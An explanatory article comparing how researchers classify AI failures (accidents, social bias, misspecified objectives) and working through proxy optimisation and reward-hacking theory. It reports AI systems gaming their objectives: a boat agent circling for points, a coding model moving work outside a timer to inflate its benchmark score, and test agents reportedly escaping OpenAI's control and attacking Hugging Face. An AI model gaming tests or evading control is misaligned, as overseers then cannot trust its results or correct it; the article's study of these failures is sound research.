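# Taxonomies of AI failure: are accidents, bias and misspecified objectives one problem or several?

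## What is meant by an AI accident, a biased system and a misspecified objective?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, rank patients for treatment, screen welfare claims and operate other software, and they sometimes do harm. Research on that harm falls largely under three headings. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a crash. A biased system puts some social group at a systematic disadvantage. A misspecified objective is a goal that designers gave a system but that differs from what they wanted, so the system can do harm by achieving it. These headings overlap, because a designer who sets the wrong goal usually intends no harm, and the resulting harm may fall mostly on one group. Whether the three are one problem or several depends on how these terms and "one problem" are defined.

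### How a learning system gets its behaviour

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Programmers once wrote the rules for generating such outputs by hand, as they did for the chess computer Deep Blue. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) contrasts such programs with machine learning, in which a training procedure finds the rules from data or experience.

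Take a spam filter, an example of supervised learning. The designers collect emails that users have marked as spam or not spam. The filter is a formula $f$ with many adjustable numbers, and it turns an email $x$ into a guess $f(x)$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the guess lies from the user's label $y$. Training then changes the adjustable numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the average loss over all $n$ examples:

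$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The filter's behaviour comes from the examples, the loss and the form of the formula. Anything the designers know about unwanted mail but leave out of these has no effect on the result. If many users press the spam button to get rid of a newsletter they once signed up for, a filter that predicts button presses perfectly will hide the newsletter from other people who asked for it.

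Reinforcement learning replaces labelled examples with trial and error. The system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and revises its policy (its way of choosing what to do) to collect more reward over time. The reward defines the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of mess and might earn that reward by covering the mess with something it can't see through.

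In both examples, the stated objective differs from the intended one. The stated objective is the target used to train, score or instruct the system. It can be a loss function, a reward, a prediction target or, for an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer, a written instruction. The intended objective is what the people who built or commissioned the system wanted it to achieve. Designers can rarely measure the intended objective directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, presses of the spam button are a proxy for unwanted mail.

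In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes an agent that does what its owner instructs from one that does what its owner intends, and adds that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. So closing the gap between stated and intended objectives does not guarantee a good outcome, because the owner may intend something bad.

A wrong objective also differs from a right objective that a system fails to meet. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as leading to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", whereas with a right objective, harm comes from too little data, badly chosen data or too crude a model. Their contrast suggests a full-achievement test: would the harm have happened even if the system had fully achieved its stated objective? The robot that hides mess would still have caused harm. But suppose a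 robot with a sound objective learns its methods in an office and then works on a factory floor, where some of those methods are dangerous. Any harm it causes there would not have happened if it had fully achieved its objective. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues worry especially about silent failures of this sort, where the system gives no sign that anything is unfamiliar.

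### Accidents, incidents and bias

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective or task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". On this definition, a misspecified objective is one source of accidents, alongside careless training and implementation errors. The definition centres on machine learning, but real accidents often also involve an inattentive operator or a badly run test programme. These cases fit better under a wider definition of an accident as unintended harm arising from how people designed, built, used or supervised a system.

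"Incident" is a record-keeping term that covers more than "accident". The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of AI-related harm. Its editors' guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Intent doesn't matter, so a scam that uses a faked video is an incident even if the video generator worked as designed, though few people would call it an accident.

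In the guide, near harm means that the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. The OECD instead reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The robot that the worker stopped would therefore be an incident under the guide but a hazard under the OECD's definitions, so counts from the two sources measure different things.

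"Bias" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In debates about AI, it usually means systematic disadvantage to a social group. In statistics, it means systematic error, so estimates are biased if they are too high or too low on average. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy for everyone is statistically biased but doesn't disadvantage any group.

A model can also be biased in the social sense without being statistically biased. In an invented example, two districts each have 100 burglaries a year. Police patrol the second district, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, twice as heavily, and they make 20 burglary arrests in the first district and 40 in the second. A model that forecasts 20 and 40 arrests has no statistical bias as an estimate of arrests. If the police then send patrols in proportion to the forecast, the second district gets twice the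 policing for the same amount of crime, which is bias in the social sense. If the forecast is used to estimate burglaries, it is statistically biased as well, because it makes burglary look twice as common in the second district as in the first. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the use of biased arrest records in predictive policing as this kind of proxy problem.

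### Value alignment, and why the research split

Alignment researchers study value misalignment, the gap between what AI systems do and what people want from them. Value alignment is commonly described as getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. LaCroix sets out this description and criticises it for leaving open whose values count. For example, a hospital that buys a system to select patients for extra care is the system's principal, the party on whose behalf it should act, but the patients' interests may differ from the hospital's.

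Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early account of the problem of misspecified objectives. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

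Later writers often shorten that line and leave out Wiener's reason for it. In the original, he warns about supervision as much as about objectives, because the danger arises when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it has finished.

Research on these failures has different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety, in which they include alignment, to philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into practical questions about accidents. They supported work on fairness but treated it as a separate subject. Fairness research, part of the wider field of AI ethics, began with systems already in use. Silva and Oduro (2026),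 in *Whose Safety?*, trace it to empirical studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and search. When a system fails, safety researchers often look for a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers look for historical inequities that the system has encoded and spread.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Interests were less divided, as 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields somewhere in their work. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. Some of that gap comes from their method, which gave each paper a single label and defined discrimination as an ethics topic from the start.

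### Four things "one problem" could mean

Some researchers reject the division. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats accidents as cases of misalignment and calls fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems". But calling several failures one problem can mean at least four things.

Calling accidents, bias and misspecified objectives one problem can mean that the same kind of fault causes them all. It can also mean that the same remedy fixes them all. Problems with different causes can share a remedy, as when the same painkiller treats a hangover and a sprained ankle. It can mean that each counts as a failure by the same standard, for example because the system departed from its owner's wishes, or because it violated somebody's rights. Finally, it can mean that the same party is accountable for the damage in every case.

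If a lift in a block of flats drops because of a worn brake and injures a tenant, and the owner also turns away applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the first failure comes from a worn part and the second from a decision. A mechanic can fix only the first, but the owner may have to answer for both. Whether they violate the same standard depends on how broadly we state it. Both violate the principle that people are entitled to housing that is safe and open to all, but an inspector needs more specific tests, such as a load test for the brake and a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants for the lettings.

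If the owner had instead skipped maintenance only in the buildings where minority tenants live, the worn brake and the refused applications would share a cause, the owner's attitude to those tenants. A new brake would then fix only part of the problem. The lift fails in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the type of failure alone how many problems there are.

Claims about what causes an AI system to fail should be distinguished from claims about the standard it must meet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to the difficulty of representing and implementing human values, which is a claim about cause. Roytburg and Miller write that a truly safe system must be just, which is a claim about the standard, and either claim could be true while the other is false.

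Six cases will put these distinctions to the test:

- A health-care risk score: an algorithm in use in health care referred too few Black patients, in Silva and Oduro's summary of the original study.
- Commercial face analysis: software for analysing faces tended to perform worse for women and for people who are not white, as Gabriel and Ghazavi note.
- A fatal self-driving test: on 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).
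- A Dutch welfare-fraud system: software scored people who claimed benefits for their risk of fraud.
- A game-playing agent that hunted points: rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, it circled and hit the same targets again and again.
- The AI agents of July 2026: models that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

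## How have AI failures been classified?

Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up dozens of schemes for classifying what can go wrong with AI. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 of these schemes and complained that they often use one term for several problems or several terms for the same problem. A bigger difficulty than vocabulary is that the schemes sort by different things, such as intent, technical cause or kind of harm, so the same event can get a different label under each.

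In an invented case, a benefits office uses a model to decide which new claims to pay at once and which to send to a fraud investigator. The office trained the model on past claims to predict which ones an investigation would find false. A strong sign of a false claim was a gap between the earnings a claimant declared and the earnings in the tax records. The office then redesigns its claim form to ask only for earnings from the claimant's main job, instead of total earnings, because the tax office already holds the rest. Nobody retrains the model, so an honest person with three part-time jobs now appears to be hiding two of them. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged 3 in every 100 honest claimants, whatever their work. It now flags 30 in every 100 honest claimants with several jobs, most of whom are women. The increase is unintended, and nobody notices it for six months.

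### Sorting by intent

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the system itself, giving eight categories. A programmer who sabotages the code acts deliberately before deployment. A hacker who flips a sign in a medical system's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases, acts deliberately after deployment. Bugs and misaligned goals count as mistakes. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware is an environmental cause, and a system that rewrites itself into something dangerous is an example of the last category of cause, the system itself.

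Yampolskiy wanted to draw attention to the "on purpose" column. Most safety researchers were studying poor design, but a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well. The matrix is less helpful for harm that nobody intended. The benefits model went wrong after deployment, so its row is clear, but its column could depend equally on the office's mistake in not retraining the model or on the change in the model's environment. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems fit several categories. The "mistake" column even includes a system that works exactly as its makers wish but that another society finds malevolent.

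By 2019 most writers on AI policy used a simpler division. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe it as a split between misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They thought that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, where we find either a malicious person to stop or an engineer who should have been more careful. They add a third category, structure, for the incentives and surroundings that push people towards risky choices. To identify structural causes, they suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently and asking whether the risk would have stayed about the same.

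Structural causes can work in two directions. AI can change incentives, for example by making it easier to track another country's nuclear submarines, which would tempt a frightened government to strike first in a crisis. This could happen without any system failing or being misused. Existing incentives can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the Uber crash in Tempe. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that jumpy brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and more cautious engineers would have faced the same pressure.

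Under the simple split, the benefits case is an accident. If the manager had skipped the test that would have caught the error because a minister had ordered the office to clear its backlog by spring, the case would be both an accident and structural. A later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts this overlap and adds that reserving the structural label for cases where structural causes are especially important would give the category vague boundaries.

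Negligence causes a similar difficulty, because it is unclear whether the benefits case is still an accident if a clerk had warned the manager about the new form. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent harm between accident and misuse. Another, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents more narrowly, as happening despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. It also separates them from misalignment, where a system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. On a strict reading, the benefits case stops being an accident once the manager skips the test, and it has no class because it isn't misuse or misalignment either.

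### Sorting by technical cause

Amodei and colleagues consider only unintended harm. They classify accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, and they name five problems, illustrating each with a hypothetical cleaning robot.

Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. Negative side effects occur when the objective covers one task and ignores everything else in the room, so a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. Reward hacking occurs when the robot finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task, such as switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess.

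The problem of scalable oversight arises when designers know what they want a system to do but can't often check whether it is doing it. For example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask the people in the office about every object, but they would soon tire of answering, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.

The remaining two problems can arise even if the objective is right. Safe exploration concerns the harm a system does while it is learning, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a system faces conditions that differ from those it was trained in, as when the robot moves from the office to the factory floor.

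The benefits case is an example of distributional shift. The objective was sound under the full-achievement test, because a model that predicted false claims perfectly would not flag honest people, whatever the form looked like.

Two years later, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind that sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the same three classes for accidents. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it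 runs. Arnold and Toner classify the game-playing boat that collected points in the wrong way as reward hacking, which they count as a specification problem.

They also invent a pair of blackouts that show why the classes matter. A power company lets software decide when to run its plants. The first blackout is a robustness failure. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the software interprets this as a huge oversupply of electricity and shuts down several plants. The company responds with a new version that detects and discards obviously wrong data. The second blackout, a specification failure, comes the next year during a heat wave, when prices are very high. The software drives the turbines hard to earn as much as possible, and dozens break because its designers left wear and tear out of the calculation. The data filter doesn't help because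 the data are correct. The company, the software and the harm are much the same in both cases, but the two failures need entirely different repairs.

In Arnold and Toner's scheme, the benefits case is a robustness failure. If the office couldn't see how often the model wrongly flagged each group, it is also an assurance failure. Both labels can apply because the first explains why the model made errors and the second explains why the errors went on for six months.

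These technical schemes leave out much of how people and organisations use AI. CSET's overview of the three classes sets aside how organisations fit AI into their existing systems and how they train operators, so it would not cover the manager who skipped the test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) addresses this sort of gap in Amodei and colleagues' list. It matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for the parts of each case that current frameworks neglect.

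*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests that the five problems, along with others such as containment and reliability, can be reduced to one, because all of them could count as instances of a single directive, "Do What I Mean". This is partly right, since the benefits office meant its model to keep working after the form changed, and the power company meant its turbines to survive the summer. But the directive states a standard that all of these systems violated. It doesn't identify a shared cause, so an engineer who knows only that the software failed to do what people meant still can't tell whether to filter the data or rewrite the objective.

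### Sorting by actor, timing and kind of harm

Slattery and colleagues use two taxonomies in the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these three questions also allows the answer "other", so there are 27 possible combinations. According to the 2024 version of *The AI risk repository*, they developed this taxonomy from Yampolskiy's matrix because the matrix was simple, comprehensive, highly cited and clear enough in its definitions.

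The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks into seven broad areas with 24 subdomains. The taxonomy has grown along with the repository. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4, which added nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories.

On the causal side, the benefits case is unintentional and happens after deployment. It is harder to settle who caused it, because the definitions depend on whether the risk was due to a decision or action by an AI system or by humans. The model flagged honest people, but the office decided to change the form, and the definitions give neither decision more weight.

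In the domain taxonomy, the case falls under "Discrimination & Toxicity", in the subdomain for unequal performance across groups. It could also go under "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations", which has a subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as sorting risks by their effects, but lack of robustness is a property of the system. The case fits both categories because that property causes the unequal performance, which is an effect. The AI Incident Database offers a separate taxonomy of technical failures alongside MIT's, so an incident there can be classified both ways.

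Misaligned goals have their own subdomain, which covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values. It includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. The description also mentions conflict with "ethical standards". Read literally, that would include discrimination, but the repository puts discrimination in a different domain.

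### Sorting for policymakers, and the place of bias

The International AI Safety Report is a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Both editions so far divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which come from widespread deployment across society. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists reliability issues, bias and loss of control as malfunctions. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists only reliability challenges and loss of control.

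The newer edition gives bias less attention because its scope was narrowed to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because biased systems were judged to be working properly. A note explains that the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The newer edition leaves the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Its malfunctions chapter mentions bias only in passing, for instance citing biased medical information as an example of hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to make things up.

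If the benefits office had used a general-purpose model, its failure would have come under bias in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, it would count as an out-of-distribution failure, a reliability problem in which a system fails on unfamiliar inputs. Neither edition covers a model built only for scoring claims.

In this scheme, misspecified objectives are no longer classified close to bias. Bengio and colleagues discuss "goal misspecification" under loss of control, as one way a system can become misaligned. They limit that section to scenarios in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A misspecified objective in a benefits office would hardly qualify, however many people it harmed, so it would have to count as a reliability problem.

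The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, lists non-discrimination among the human rights that AI can support or threaten, and covers the exclusion of communities and languages in a section on culture and autonomy. Between January 2025 and July 2026, then, bias moved in these international assessments from a kind of malfunction to a question of rights, though what biased systems do had not changed. The new category also suggests different remedies. A malfunction calls for an engineering fix, while the panel's discussion of rights turns to transparency, accountability and access to justice, which for a wrongly flagged claimant would mean an explanation and an appeal.

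The other schemes disagree about bias just as much:

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where bias goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Timing and cause | No class; the closest entry is a system that picks up bad behaviour from bad data |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Intent and incentives | A kind of accident, mentioned once |
| Amodei and colleagues | Where the design process went wrong | Outside the five problems, as a related topic |
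| Arnold and Toner | Technical cause | A kind of accident |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy | Effects, for the most part | A class of its own |
| Bengio, 2025 | Policy category | A kind of malfunction |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Policy category | Outside the scope |
| United Nations | Policy category | Human rights, and culture |

People tend to give bias its own class when they sort failures by effect, but to divide it among other classes when they sort by cause, because "bias" describes who is worse off, not how that came about. In an example invented by Arnold and Toner, developers train and test a skin-cancer app mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of Black patients die. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure because the app was used on people unlike those in its data. An MIT coder could also correctly file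 it under unequal performance across groups.

This matters for typologies that list bias next to technical or moral failures. Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), for example, list algorithmic bias and value misalignment as separate modes of AI failure. The two terms mean different things, but one system can both disadvantage a group and depart from what its owner intended, as the benefits model does. Listing the terms separately therefore can't show that the failures themselves are separate.

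### What a taxonomy has to do

We can ask that a classification cover every failure, put each in only one class, and help people decide what to do.

Few of these schemes have mutually exclusive classes. Amodei and colleagues come closest by distinguishing a wrong objective from a right objective badly learned, since the full-achievement test has a yes-or-no answer for each harm. But this distinction works better for single faults than for whole events. If the benefits model had also learned from biased past investigations, its objective would have been faulty too, and the same event would have involved both a wrong objective and a distributional shift.

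Full coverage is easier to achieve, but a taxonomy can achieve it without being informative. The MIT causal taxonomy can classify any risk because each of its three questions allows the answer "other", but marking a risk "other" three times tells readers little about it. Dividing risks into accident, misuse and structure also covers most of them, but it puts a cleaning robot knocking over a vase in the same class as a fatal car crash. Amodei and colleagues cover fewer problems and say more about each. Bengio and colleagues deliberately did not aim for full coverage.

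Technical schemes give the most help with repairs, although finding the right class is only the start. One method that Amodei and colleagues discuss for distributional shift gives more weight to those old training examples that resemble the new situation. Write $x$ for what the model knows about a claim and $y$ for whether the claim is false, with $p_0$ for the probabilities under the old form and $p^*$ for those under the new one. The method multiplies the weight of each old claim by

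$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that kinds of claim that have become more common count for more in training. It relies on an assumption called covariate shift:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

In words, the mix of claims may change, but a claim with given features must be as likely to be false as before.

The benefits case breaks this assumption. Suppose 80% of claims with an earnings gap were false under the old form, but only 10% are false under the new one. Gaps are now more common, so the method gives the old claims with gaps more weight. But the model still learns from those claims that a gap means an 80% chance of fraud, and it keeps flagging honest people. The office needs either to retrain the model on a sample of new claims that investigators have checked or to put the old box back on the form. Amodei and colleagues warn that the covariate shift assumption is very strong and can't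 be tested, which could lead to silent failures. An office could pick the right class, apply this standard remedy and wrongly believe that it had solved the problem.

Looking at structure, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend, shows that the office should test the model whenever a form changes and resist a deadline that leaves no time for testing. Comparing error rates for men and women, or writing to the people under investigation for fraud they hadn't committed, depends on somebody recording who was harmed. No technical label would have led to any of these steps. An investigator would do better to record the technical fault, the structural causes and the people harmed separately than to argue over which single category the case belongs in.

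## How does a misspecified objective produce a failure?

When a system does harm by achieving its objective, more data, a better algorithm or a faster computer can make the harm worse.

### The mechanism in a small example

Suppose a school's intended objective is for its pupils to do well in both maths and French. Teachers notice that pupils with good maths marks usually have good French marks too, because hard-working pupils study both. The school therefore uses the maths mark as a proxy for doing well overall. It then buys an app that plans each pupil's ten hours of weekly study, and sets the app to maximise the maths mark.

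Let $a$ be the hours spent on maths and $b$ the hours spent on French, so $a + b = 10$. Each extra hour helps less than the one before, so suppose the two marks are $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$. The school cares about the total:

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

A pupil who splits the time evenly, 5 and 5, gets a total of 4.47. The app counts only maths, so it moves all 10 to maths and leaves 0 for the other subject, and the total falls to 3.16. Maths marks tracked overall success because hard work raised both marks. The app raises the maths mark without making anybody work harder, so the maths mark no longer tracks overall success.

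The damage is easy to miss at first. The first hour that the app takes from French lowers the total by only 0.02, but the last lowers it by 0.84. If a pupil used to spend 2 hours on maths and 8 on French, the app even helps for a while:

| Maths hours | French hours | Maths mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

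A school that checked the totals halfway through would conclude that the app worked. The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If the school valued $a + b$ instead, moving hours from French to maths would make no difference.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the same problem in a more general model. A state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A robot's objective counts only some of these attributes. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with each attribute, so when $C(s) = 0$, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

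Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If a pupil still had some French hours left, the app could score higher by moving a few minutes to maths, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest value may be tolerable. Nobody can study French for less than zero hours, so the total in the school example can't fall below 3.16. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility $u$, the set

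$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, the person ends up below any level of utility we care to name. It doesn't matter which attributes the objective includes or how the robot optimises. If the condition fails, this guarantee of loss fails too.

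Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement would end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls quickly.

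The result assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot never stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either of two changes can prevent the loss. If the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain on its objective is a real gain, but this is hard to do without a list of what the objective omits. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals to cover whatever they care about most at the time. This works if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The second condition was Wiener's concern about supervision in 1960.

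### When can a proxy go wrong at all?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could ever mislead an optimiser, whatever route the optimiser takes. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to earn and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

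$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, a switch from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would look like an improvement on the proxy but make things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner. If only the attic earns a point, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

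Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.1 and does nothing else. This policy earns 0.1 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, but to the owner the first is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

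For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition for this. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one straight line.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the reward for washing dishes is hackable if some possible policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, since that policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this sort of reason.

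*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its results, relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. If the app moves a pupil from 2 hours of maths to 7, the pupil's total rises from 4.24 to 4.38, so this isn't reward hacking, even though 7 hours is past the point that gives the highest total. Moving the pupil to 10 hours is reward hacking, because the total falls below 4.24.

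### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of language models have no formula for a good answer, so they often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how answer quality changes as this second training continues.

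Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell:

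$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the original language model, the square root of a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the later loss offsets it. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for values up to 60,000.

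Random error in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, some high proxy scores would be due to luck, so the true score would lag behind the proxy but keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was less well behaved or the fall had another cause, such as systematic errors that optimisation exploits.

More preference data improved the gold scores and reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gold standard behind these results is itself a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that skip the separate reward model, although it also used a model, GPT-4, to judge quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*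 (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

### From a boat race to coding models

The best-known early case of reward hacking is the game-playing boat that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in a 2016 post for OpenAI. The boat's points were a proxy for progress in the race. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that simple systems like this found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident.

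Developers train language models to write software by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests. Passing tests is a proxy for working software. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview had to make a training program faster. According to the summary *Reward Hacking*, it moved the work into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover, so its score went up without any real gain in speed.

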